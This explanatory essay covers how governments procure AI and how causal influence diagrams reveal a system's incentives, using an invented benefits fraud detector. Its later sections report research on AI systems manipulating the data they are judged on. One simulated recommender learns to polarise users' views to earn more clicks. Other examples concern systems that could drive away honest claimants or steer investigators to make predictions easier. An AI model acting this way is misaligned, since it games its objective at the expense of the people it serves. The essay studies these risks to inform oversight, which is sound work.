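Federal agencies in the United States buy AI under two memos from Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The broader memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for most AI that agencies buy through calls for bids issued from 30 September 2025. It doesn't require vendors to state a model's training objective, list its inputs or describe how its outputs affect later data.

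The memo instead encourages agencies to specify results and leave the method to the vendor. It says an agency that ties bonuses to performance must consider whether its measures match what it wants to achieve. That is the right question about the benefits system, but the memo applies it to the contract's measures, not to the quantity the model maximises. If the contract rewards a high share of checked claims having recorded fraud, a vendor whose system keeps finding the same kinds of fraud could earn the bonus every year.

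When a system seriously affects people's rights or access to services, agencies should require the vendor to describe it in enough detail for an impact assessment. An agency could use this provision to ask about objectives and feedback, if its officials knew they needed to.

The strictest terms cover data and testing. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. A supplier that sold one fraud detector to several agencies would need their permission to retrain it each year on their findings. Each agency would at least learn from the request that its findings go back into the product, but the supplier wouldn't have to mention the frauds missing from those findings. A supplier that kept a separate model for each customer could also argue that the ban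 didn't apply.

Agencies must also run independent tests with their own data, keep that data from the vendor, and make it as similar as possible to the data in real use. This is sound advice for most software, but the benefits agency would have trouble following it because it knows the outcome only for claims that the system picked. For a fair test, investigators would first have to check a random sample of claims. Vought's memo doesn't mention this difficulty, which a causal diagram of the purchase would make fairly obvious.

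In the second memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to request four things from vendors of large language models: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report bad outputs. These cards often summarise the training process, the risks and the results on standard tests, and vendors rarely produce all three types. An agency that wants more can ask about the instructions built into the model, the filters on its outputs, and what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy. These questions concern political neutrality and truthfulness. They could reveal part of a language model's objective, but none is about what happens to its outputs later.

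Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights (the numbers it has learned). A causal diagram would not reveal weights. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

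The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, spent much of 2026 rewriting a standard AI clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI, so it would have applied to the fraud detector. It would have required contractors to hand over, on request, documents on a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". An official could have used that wording to ask for the system's objective and a list of its inputs. But the draft required only existing commercial documents, so a supplier that had never written down how its system affected its own data would have had no such document to hand over.

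The same draft prohibited using government data to train or improve any AI model. Read literally, this would have stopped the benefits system's retraining, and so ended its feedback loop, unless the contracting officer agreed otherwise. The model would then have grown steadily more out of date.

Industry objected to the draft. By June the clause covered only large language models, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted a new trade-secret exception to the duty to provide documents. The final version took effect on 19 October. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. A fraud detector made of decision trees is not covered, but it might be if the supplier added a chatbot to explain the scores.

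The final clause does deal with changes to a model. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. Even if the clause covered the benefits system, the supplier would have to report a retrained version only if it was worse in one of these ways. A version that had gradually stopped finding one type of fraud might not look worse, because its share of successful checks could stay at 9%.

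### European clauses, an engineering standard and the UK register

The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, revised in March 2025, are voluntary terms that a public buyer can attach to its contract. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer and has the supplier hand over the technical documentation along with the instructions for use. This helps a procurement officer because the documentation has to state the system's objective, while the instructions do not. The documentation also covers inputs and planned changes, so it should mention retraining.

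The agency could also use a contract to demand the documentation now, although the law will not require it before December 2027. But the clauses follow the act closely, and neither the clauses nor the act requires the supplier to explain how a score affects what investigators find and what the next version learns from those findings.

IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the process of buying AI, from defining the problem and evaluating the vendor and product to negotiating the contract and monitoring the result. An agency that followed it could ask about objectives, inputs, retraining and later data at several stages. How much the agency learned would depend on its questions, because the standard doesn't prescribe a single description that every supplier must provide.

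In Britain, DWP described its model for benefit advances in the public register created under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must use the standard, which covers systems they build as well as those they buy. Its template has fields for a tool's purpose, its place in the decision, human review, the model's task, inputs and outputs, its data, and its maintenance. Retraining can be described under maintenance and the objective, less naturally, under the model's task, but no field covers how outputs affect later data.

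A department can nevertheless put useful causal information into the template. DWP disclosed that it uses a random control group and that staff don't see the scores, both of which bear directly on the feedback loop. A department that bought its system might find this harder, since it can only publish what it knows. Departments can also withhold fields, as DWP did with 17. And the entry may appear long after the agency has signed the contract, when campaigners can still use it but it is too late to inform the purchase.

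### How officials buy AI in practice

These forms and clauses depend on a buyer who asks questions, understands the answers and can walk away. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, examined how far American cities fit that description. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, mostly people in technology departments, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates. They found participants through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Smaller places, which probably have fewer specialists, may be worse off than the study suggests.

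Officials often did not know what to ask. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of false answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Cities' ordinary software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but usually not whether a model measured the right thing or whether its training data resembled the cases it would be used on.

Asking vendors better questions solved only part of the problem. A privacy manager whose department asked for performance figures said the department couldn't tell whether the figures were good. Officials wanted thresholds or an outside certificate, but the available guidance left such judgements to each city. A causal diagram could be just as hard to judge. The benefits agency's procurement officer might receive a correct one and not know whether a missing arrow from score to recorded fraud was a reasonable assumption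 or a serious mistake.

Many vendors refused to answer, often claiming that the information was proprietary. They withheld accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, and some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. A buyer who doesn't know this can't tell whether a feedback loop exists. In an earlier study summarised by Kuehnert and colleagues, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) sent records requests to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked information such as the training data or the inputs behind a decision.

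Officials' ability to insist on an answer depended a good deal on their city's rules. One technology director, called Rebecca in the study, worked in a city where every AI purchase had to pass an AI review. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and purchases went ahead despite the vendor's refusal. Some cities also found that they could not easily leave a vendor after signing, because the vendor had added AI features to software they already depended on.

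This evidence favours a legal duty over voluntary questions, at least for information that vendors have and would prefer to withhold. A supplier can tell one small city that its objective is secret and sell to another city instead, but it can't refuse a regulator whose approval it needs everywhere. The study provides less evidence about information that no one has written down.

Officials also disagree about what the documents are for. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors often saw the sheets as a way to advertise, and the coalition's public registry encouraged this by working as a marketplace. Some officials wanted evidence of quality, while one cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. Many sheets contained little about training data or test results.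 Agencies got more from the sheets when they followed up on vague answers, for instance by asking what a vendor's "mandatory human review" involved.

A diagram might help in such a conversation. An official at the benefits agency could point to the box for recorded fraud and ask what leads to it, without knowing any statistics. The diagram would help less if the agency filed it as an attachment and never discussed it.

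The most awkward finding for procurement reform is that cities often buy AI without a tender. Johnson and colleagues describe several routes:

- An employee pays for a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, because the price is below the limit that triggers a tender.
- A company, university or foundation donates the system. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software free of charge.
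- The city "piggybacks" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without changing the terms.

The study concludes that most AI reaches cities by such routes. That conclusion is based on officials' accounts rather than a count of purchases, and a city can't easily count tools its technology department doesn't know about. Three of the seven cities responded by setting up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap products. One ran its review through the purchasing software every department already used, so it was fairly confident it would catch new systems.

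A fraud detector for a large benefits agency would cost far too much for a purchasing card. The agency could still get one through a piggyback contract, or as a new feature in claims software it bought years ago. The supplier might not have to complete a FactSheet in either case, and a requirement for causal diagrams that applied only to tenders would miss both. Requiring suppliers to file a diagram before putting the system into service would apply however the agency bought it.

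## What a diagram of objective and inputs lets a reader infer

A persistent procurement officer might get the supplier to disclose what the fraud detector maximises, which inputs it uses and what happens to investigators' findings. She would still have to work out what these facts imply together. One way is to draw a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram that marks a system's decisions and objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use such a diagram to identify which variables a system could benefit from observing and which it could benefit from controlling. One of its examples is a classifier for job applications that should not use a candidate's ethnicity.

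### Decisions, objectives and information links

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives the definition that later work uses. A decision node, usually a square, stands for something the system chooses, such as which claims to check. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for the quantity the system maximises and has no outgoing arrows. All other variables are structure nodes, usually circles. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, which means the system has the variable's value when it decides.

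Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to work out what an AI system must do if training has given it an optimal decision rule for its objective. They say the system has an "incentive" to respond to a variable if every optimal rule responds to it. The term describes the optimal rules and does not imply that the system has desires.

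Their first case is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram has one chain of causes and three further arrows:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade

gender → predicted grade

predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Gender affects nothing except the prediction.

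To find out which inputs are useful, a reader has to know when one variable carries information about another. Statisticians use a rule called d-separation. The reader follows each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and looks at every variable W along the way:

- If the arrows pass through W (A → W → B) or both leave it (A ← W → B), the path is open until someone observes W. Race carries information about a student's education, for example, but adds nothing once the university knows the school.
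- If two arrows meet at W (A → W ← B), the path is closed until someone observes W or something that W affects. Suppose fraud and writing in a second language both lead people to leave boxes blank. Among claims with many blanks, learning that the claimant wrote in a second language makes fraud less likely, although the two are otherwise unrelated.

An input can have value only if an open path connects it to the utility, given the other inputs and the decision. Without such a path, the input adds no information about how any choice will turn out beyond what the other inputs provide, so the system could do just as well without it. High school has such a path, but gender does not.

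The reader then deletes the useless information links. A response incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path still runs from that variable to the decision, because changes travel only forward along arrows and the best rule can ignore useless inputs. In the grade case, the predictor never receives race as an input, but a path still runs from race through high school to the prediction, while no path remains from gender. A response incentive on race would mean that every optimal predictor is unfair in the sense that changing a student's race, with all its knock-on effects, would change some predictions.

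The university could remove this incentive by withholding the high school from the model. That is a drastic fix in such a small example, because gender would be the only input left and the best model would predict the same grade for everyone.

In the second case, a system chooses which posts to show a user to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect clicks. An instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility, which means the system must be able to change the variable and the change must be able to alter the objective. Opinions lie on such a path. For instance, a system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable.

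Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Posts would still change opinions, but no arrow would run from the changed opinions to the objective. This works only if the separate model doesn't reflect the effect of earlier posts, so they propose training it on posts offered one at a time.

### The benefits system, arrow by arrow

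The diagram below covers one year of the fraud detector's work. "Selection" is the decision about which claims to check. The agency can check only a fixed number of claims, so the system can't select them all. The arrows are invented, and a real system would have many more inputs.

| Arrow | Reason for drawing it |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood → selection | It is an input |
| Blank boxes → selection | It is an input |
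| Weekday of the claim → selection | It is an input |
| Ethnic origin → neighbourhood | Ethnic groups live in different parts of the city |
| Ethnic origin → first language | Families pass on their languages |
| First language → blank boxes | People skip questions they don't understand |
| Actual fraud → blank boxes | Some people leave out what would expose them |
| Neighbourhood → thoroughness of local office | Each area has its own investigators |
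| Thoroughness of local office → recorded fraud | Careful investigators find more |
| Actual fraud → recorded fraud | Investigators mostly record fraud that happened |
| Selection → recorded fraud | Investigators record fraud only in claims they check |
| Recorded fraud → objective | The supplier maximises the fraud recorded this year |

The supplier's diagram has no directed path from ethnic origin to actual fraud, so the supplier is claiming that people of every origin are equally honest. The system can still have an incentive to respond to ethnic origin, because origin affects where people live and neighbourhood is useful to the system. Thorough offices record more fraud, so the best rule may pick more claims from their areas. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes a similar case in which a model predicts car accidents. In that example, race affects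 a driver's address, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen.

A regulator might ask the supplier to drop neighbourhood as an input. This would not be enough, because the diagram shows a second path from ethnic origin through first language and blank boxes to selection. Weekday is useless to the system, so the supplier could drop it.

The agency might instead set up one central team of investigators, so that thoroughness no longer depends on the area. It would be natural to expect neighbourhood to become useless too. But an open path remains:

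neighbourhood ← ethnic origin → first language → blank boxes ← actual fraud → recorded fraud → objective

The path is open because the system observes blank boxes, where two arrows meet. Neighbourhood is a clue to a claimant's first language, which helps to tell whether blanks are suspicious. If the supplier made first language an input, the path would close and neighbourhood would add nothing further, but first language would then affect selection directly.

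*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of the same structure. In a hypothetical music course, men and women do equally well in the final exam, but an early test fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. The best predictor that uses only the early test scores women 0.04 lower than men on average, although the exam results it was trained on show no gap. Adding gender as an input removes the gap. It also lowers the prediction for women who passed the early test, from 0.905 to 0.903, and they might reasonably object to this.

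The only variable the system could have an incentive to control is recorded fraud, because it is the only one between selection and the objective, and the agency wants the system to increase it. With this objective, the system cannot score higher by changing who claims.

### Counting one year or two

Suppose the supplier's contract pays for frauds found over two years, and the supplier trains the system to maximise that total. The diagram then needs another path: selection this year → who claims next year → fraud recorded next year → objective. Selection already affected who claims the next year, because checks delay payments and put some people off. But that effect now lies on a path to the objective, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on who claims.

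Invented figures show how it might be worthwhile. North and South each have 1,000 claims a year, of which 90 are fraudulent in North and 80 in South. The agency can check 1,000 claims a year, and this year it has to send all its investigators to one district. They find every fraud among the claims they check, and each district has as many frauds next year as this year. A year of checks in South would lead 500 honest people there to stop claiming, while a year of checks in North would lead nobody to stop. Next year the agency checks the district with the higher rate of fraud first and uses any remaining checks in the other.

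| Choice this year | Found this year | Found next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| South | 80 | 125 | 205 |

A system that counts frauds found over one year picks North, while one that counts them over two years picks South. Checking South drives away honest claimants, so only 500 people claim there the next year, including all 80 fraudsters. The other 500 checks then find 45 frauds in North.

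The formal definition isolates this gain. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every best rule, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

E[U<sub>X(d)</sub>] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the objective under the best rule, and U<sub>X(d)</sub> is the objective when X alone takes the value it would have had under d. Let X be who claims next year and d be choosing North. The investigators still go to South this year and find 80 frauds, but next year's claimants are the people who would have claimed if the investigators had gone to North. The agency then finds 90 frauds next year, for a total of 170. The total under the best rule is 205, so the system gains 35 through its effect on who claims.

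One answer is to go back to counting a single year. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer another in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, which keeps the later years but removes the unwanted path from the objective. The supplier would score the system on the frauds it would have found next year if the claimants had been those who come forward under some default choice. With North as the default, choosing South is worth 170 and choosing North 180, so the best rule picks North again. Estimating who would have claimed is difficult. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step in time, so the supplier would need a model of claimants' behaviour that it trusted.

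A system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. If South had 100 frauds instead of 80, a system that counted only one year would choose South for that reason alone, and the same 500 honest people would stop claiming. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for things that are hard to damage by accident, and they say that proving this about a real system is an open problem. People's willingness to claim benefits probably doesn't meet that condition.

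### What an incentive on paper leaves open

Under these criteria, a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one set of functions that fits its arrows produces it. Carey and colleagues prove their control criterion by constructing such a set, in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else stays at zero. Nobody can therefore rule out more cases from the arrows alone than the criterion does. But the agency's system may have different functions and no such incentive. If nobody in South had been put off by the checks, or if only fraudsters had, the arrows in the two-year diagram could be the same and the figures would favour North.

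Ashurst and colleagues write that incentives can "only be excluded, not confirmed" from a graph. They measured how often a possible effect was real, using a related criterion for whether a model's predictions differ between groups by more than the data it learned from. Of 1,000 random six-variable models that met the criterion, 20% showed a gap of more than 0.01. Under a stricter criterion, for training objectives that reward accurate probabilities, 16% did. Random models are a poor guide to how often benefits systems would show such effects, but the results suggest that a path in a diagram is a reason to test the system rather than a finding against it.

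An agency can use a causal diagram to exclude bad paths without access to the model, so it could check a proprietary system or one that the supplier hasn't built yet. If the diagram shows a bad path, the agency could ask for an objective that removes it before signing the contract, when the change is cheap.

The diagram also omits the exact form of the objective, which can greatly affect the gap between groups. Ashurst and colleagues imagine a model that uses job applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a test. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Four in five men studied mathematics, and four in five women studied statistics. If the developer rewards accurate probabilities, the best model gives scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and men's average score is 0.012 higher than women's. If the developer counts only right and wrong answers, the best model predicts that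 every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, and the gap grows to 0.6. The diagram is the same in both cases, so a filing would need to include the objective's formula alongside it.

When a diagram rules out a response incentive, it shows only that at least one optimal rule ignores the variable. Other rules may still use it. The university's predictor, for example, could use gender if it had learned an accidental pattern from too little data. The results also assume an optimal rule, which real training may not reach, and they don't establish whether a trained system pursues its stated objective. The criteria give only a yes or a no, so a regulator can't use them to distinguish a strong incentive from a trivial one.

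Finally, the graph has to be correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from design choices. The supplier of the benefits system knows which inputs it connected and what the system maximises, but may not know why people leave boxes blank.

### A recommender with a hidden variable

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show how much can depend on one omitted variable. They studied systems that recommend news and learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time. The obvious diagram contains the system's record of past clicks, its recommendations and its reward. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with it, because every path from a recommendation to the reward runs only through recorded clicks, which the designers want the system to influence.

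Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article on national politics. A diagram of the news recommender therefore needs a variable for each user's real interests. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to later interests, because what people read can change what they care about. This adds a path from recommendations to interests to clicks to reward, from which a reader can infer that the system may have an incentive to change users' interests.

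Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this incentive necessary but not sufficient for manipulation, so they ran a simulation. A standard learning algorithm made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of simulated user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The users became more partisan when they saw articles from the other side. With left-leaning users, the system first tested their tastes, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half of the session, it showed left-wing articles to these users, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and did not use this strategy on centrists. A crude comparison policy without the strategy earned similar rewards, but repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy.

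The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation is not evidence that real readers react this way. It does show that an ordinary algorithm can find and use such a path when one exists and increases its reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also doubt the remedy of rewarding predicted clicks. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on a model of her old opinions will keep withholding political articles. The supplier would have to separate natural changes of mind from those the system caused, which they consider an unsolved problem.

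### Several decisions and several agents

The three criteria apply to a single decision. The two-year example has two decisions, and the criteria applied only because it assumed a fixed rule for next year's. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes this shortcut and another, treating a series of choices as one decision. With the second shortcut, a reader can no longer tell which choice an incentive belongs to.

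*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends part of the method by proving a test for useful inputs when one system makes several decisions. The reader deletes a useless information link, checks whether that has made another one useless, and repeats until no useless links remain. The test requires that the system's best next rule never depends on which rules it followed before. For systems that retain too little information to meet this condition, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary and leaves open whether the others are.

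Other people's decisions are harder to handle. An ordinary influence diagram includes fraudsters only as part of the environment. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that multi-agent versions give an adversary its own decisions and objectives. A multi-agent diagram would suit the benefits system, since a fraudster who hears that blank fields attract attention will fill them in. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that extra information can leave a system worse off when others adapt to it.

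They also give an example in which the single-decision test misses an incentive. In a common design for learning systems, one component chooses actions to maximise the grade it gets from a second component. The diagram has no path from the first component's action through the outside world to that grade. But the second component has learned to give grades that predict real rewards, so the first behaves as if it were trying to control the world. Similarly, a supplier of a fraud detector could honestly file a diagram in which the objective is "the score from our evaluation model". If that model had learned from two years of findings, the detector could have an incentive to drive away honest claimants even though the diagram showed no path for it, so a regulator should also ask what the evaluation model learned from.

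Researchers still use the diagrams to study advanced AI. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that uses them and their multi-agent counterparts to define deception and manipulation by AI systems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### The same facts in a paragraph

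A supplier could object that it doesn't need a diagram to explain the benefits system. It could file this instead:

> The system picks claims using the claimant's neighbourhood, the number of blank boxes and the weekday. We train it to maximise the fraud that investigators record this year. They record fraud only in claims the system picks, and some local offices investigate more thoroughly than others. People leave boxes blank to hide fraud or because they are writing in a second language. Ethnic origin affects where people live and which language they learn first. We know of no other direct effects among these variables.

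The paragraph lists all twelve direct effects that the diagram shows as arrows. Every conclusion above about the one-year system follows from it too, because d-separation requires only the list of direct effects. The paragraph is also easier to read than the table, and the supplier could add how strong each effect is.

The last sentence matters most, and a supplier would be most likely to leave it out. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the supplier believes that ethnic origin has no effect on fraud or never considered the question. In a causal diagram, readers who know the convention will take a missing arrow from ethnic origin to fraud to mean that the supplier claims there is no effect.

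Some conclusions are also harder to reach from a paragraph than from a diagram. A careful reader of a paragraph would probably notice that ethnic origin can affect selection through neighbourhood, since this only requires joining two facts. Far fewer would work out that neighbourhood stays useful after the agency centralises its investigations, since this requires tracing a path of six arrows, some of them backwards. Software can trace the path from a list of arrows. Ashurst and colleagues used PyCID, a free program for analysing such graphs, and a regulator could run it on every filing it received.

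The supplier could run the analysis itself and write the results in plain English: "Ethnic origin may affect selection through neighbourhood and through blank boxes." A council member would find that sentence more useful than the paragraph or the diagram. But it covers only the questions the supplier thought of or wanted to answer. With the full list of effects, a critic can ask other questions, such as what happens if the agency drops an input or pays for results over two years.

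A regulator therefore needs a complete list of direct effects, the formula for the objective, and a statement that the supplier knows of no other effects. A drawing of ten variables would make the list easier to follow. A drawing of all forty of the system's inputs might well be hard to read, and a table would work better.

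## How feedback loops can be documented

A list of direct effects can describe one year of the fraud detector's work, but not the feedback loop that annual retraining creates. Standard causal diagrams can't contain loops, so a drafter can easily omit one, as two drawings in Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) show.

In Lam's block diagram, data go into a model, the model's decision causes an outcome, and the outcome may become future data. Lam's causal diagram of the same system shows the data affecting the decision and the decision affecting the outcome, but it has no arrow from the outcome back to the data. A supplier that redrew its data-flow chart as a causal diagram could unintentionally omit its feedback loop in the same way.

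### Unrolling the loop through time

In an unrolled diagram, each variable has a separate copy for each year, so the circle becomes a chain:

model 2027 → selection 2027 → recorded fraud 2027 → model 2028 → selection 2028 → recorded fraud 2028

The supplier can draw one year and mark the arrows that cross into the next, instead of drawing every year separately. By doing so, it claims that the same arrows hold every year, which may stop being true if, for example, the agency reorganises its offices.

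The benefits system has more than one loop. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on models that affect their own data, and they list several types of loop. Four of them could occur here:

| Type of loop | Path in the benefits system |
|---|---|
| Model | Selection this year → recorded fraud this year → model next year |
| Outcome | Score this year → how hard investigators look → recorded fraud this year → model next year |
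| Sampling | Selection this year → who claims next year → recorded fraud next year → model the year after |
| Adversarial | Selection this year → what fraudsters learn to write → blank boxes next year → selection next year |

A data-flow chart would show only the model loop. The adversarial loop doesn't depend on retraining, so it would continue even if the supplier froze the model.

### Two districts with the same fraud rate

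A regulator can know that a feedback loop exists without knowing how much harm it does. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, East and West, but past investigators happened to find 12 frauds in East and 8 in West. The agency checks 100 claims a year and uses past finds to decide where to check. It picks claims at random within each district, so 100 checks find 10 frauds on average.

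| | All checks go to the district with more finds | Checks are split in proportion to finds |
|---|---|---|
| Past finds, East and West | 12 and 8 (East has 60%) | 12 and 8 (East has 60%) |
| After one year | 22 and 8 (73%) | 18 and 12 (60%) |
| After two years | 32 and 8 (80%) | 24 and 16 (60%) |

Under the first rule, nobody checks West again, so the agency cannot discover its mistake. The proportional rule never corrects the false difference either, though it seems fairer. Under it, 60 checks in East produce 6 finds and 40 checks in West produce 4. Dividing finds by checks would show equal rates, but the system only counts finds. The gap between the districts grows from 4 to 8, which an official could easily mistake for confirmation that they differ.

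Many fraud detectors would avoid this error. A model trained on individual checked claims learns how often a check finds fraud, which is 10% in both districts. But the supplier could reintroduce the error by using each district's past fraud findings as an input or by treating unchecked claims as honest.

An unrolled diagram would help a regulator here. A system that corrects for uneven checking has to use the number of checks as well as the finds, so its diagram should have an arrow from this year's checks directly to next year's model. If that arrow is missing, the regulator should ask why. But the diagram can't distinguish the two rules in the table, because both rules produce the same arrows.

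*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem in software that decides where to send police. It models the problem with an urn in which red and black balls stand for crimes recorded in two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

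When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level. Its probability distribution, called a beta distribution, depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the benefits agency chose its checks one at a time in this way, starting from 12 and 8, East's long-run share would average 60%. But the final split would mostly reflect early luck, and there would be an 18% chance that West ended up with more than half.

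Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the process eventually sends everyone to the area with the higher rate, which they call runaway feedback. This can take a very long time. If West's fraud rate were 11% and the agency split its 100 yearly checks in proportion to finds, West would on average need well over a century just to catch up with East. So an agency that retrains once a year should probably worry more about a false difference that persists than about runaway feedback.

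The feedback loop develops faster in a system that discards old records, because each new record makes up a larger share of those that remain. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of policing with such a system, using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Based on the true rates, 56.7% of officers should have gone to one of two areas, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

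Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from the area that police visit more. If 90% of visits go to one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the benefits example with proportional checks, it would keep 40% of East's 6 finds and 60% of West's 4, which adds 2.4 to each area's total. East's share would fall from 60% to 58% in the first year and continue towards 50%. But the remedy does nothing if all checks go to East, since the system would then drop everything it found.

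Residents' crime reports also help, because they don't depend on where the police go. In the simulations they reduced the error but did not remove it. Tip-offs from the public could do the same for the benefits agency. All these results assume that discoveries and reports follow the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solutions may fail otherwise. If East's investigators were more thorough, the corrected system would still send too many checks there.

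### Predictions that change the outcome

Checks in the two districts change which frauds the agency records, but not how many people commit fraud. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts that a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also prevent the outcome they predict. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital that offers extra care to patients who a model predicts will return, so fewer of them do.

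Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. In causal terms, D(θ) describes what happens after an intervention that sets the model to θ. A model θ<sub>S</sub> is at a *stable point* if

θ<sub>S</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z ~ D(θ<sub>S</sub>)</sub> [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z is a case, ℓ is the model's error on it, and E is the average over cases. "Arg min" is the model with the smallest average error. The formula therefore means that no other model has a lower average error on the data that θ<sub>S</sub> itself produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

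Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the model's prediction, and it applies easily to the benefits agency. Suppose half of the checked claims have many blank boxes and half have few. Investigators who can't see the model's scores record fraud in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. When investigators can see a score, the rate of fraud they record rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every point the score is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for every point below.

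A model is trained before anyone sees its scores, and it gives claims with many blanks a score of 70%. Investigators who see that score then record fraud in 75% of these claims. The retrained model gives a score of 75%, and the recorded rate rises to 76.25%. With further retraining, both settle at about 76.7%. The model now looks perfectly accurate for this group, but about 6.7 percentage points of the recorded rate come from investigators' reaction to its scores.

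A stable model need not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *optimal* if it has the lowest average error when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ<sub>O</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z ~ D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(Z; θ)]

In the example, the optimal model gives scores of 90% and 10%, and investigators record fraud in 80% and 20% of claims. Each score is ten points off, but the average squared error is 0.170, down from 0.179 at the stable point, because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which is predicting well under current conditions, from steering, which is moving the data to where prediction is easier. The agency would not want its supplier to reduce errors by steering investigators.

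Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how strongly the slope of the error responds to the data, and γ is the least curvature of the error as the model's settings change. In the benefits example, each retraining cuts the remaining distance to the stable point to a quarter. They also describe a case where the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

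The theory gives regulators reason to be suspicious of a reassuring filing. A supplier might report that its scores have matched the findings for three years and that retraining no longer changes the model. Both would be true at a stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable points converge on the model with the highest error after deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes models that shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Regulators would learn more from findings that investigators record without seeing the score.

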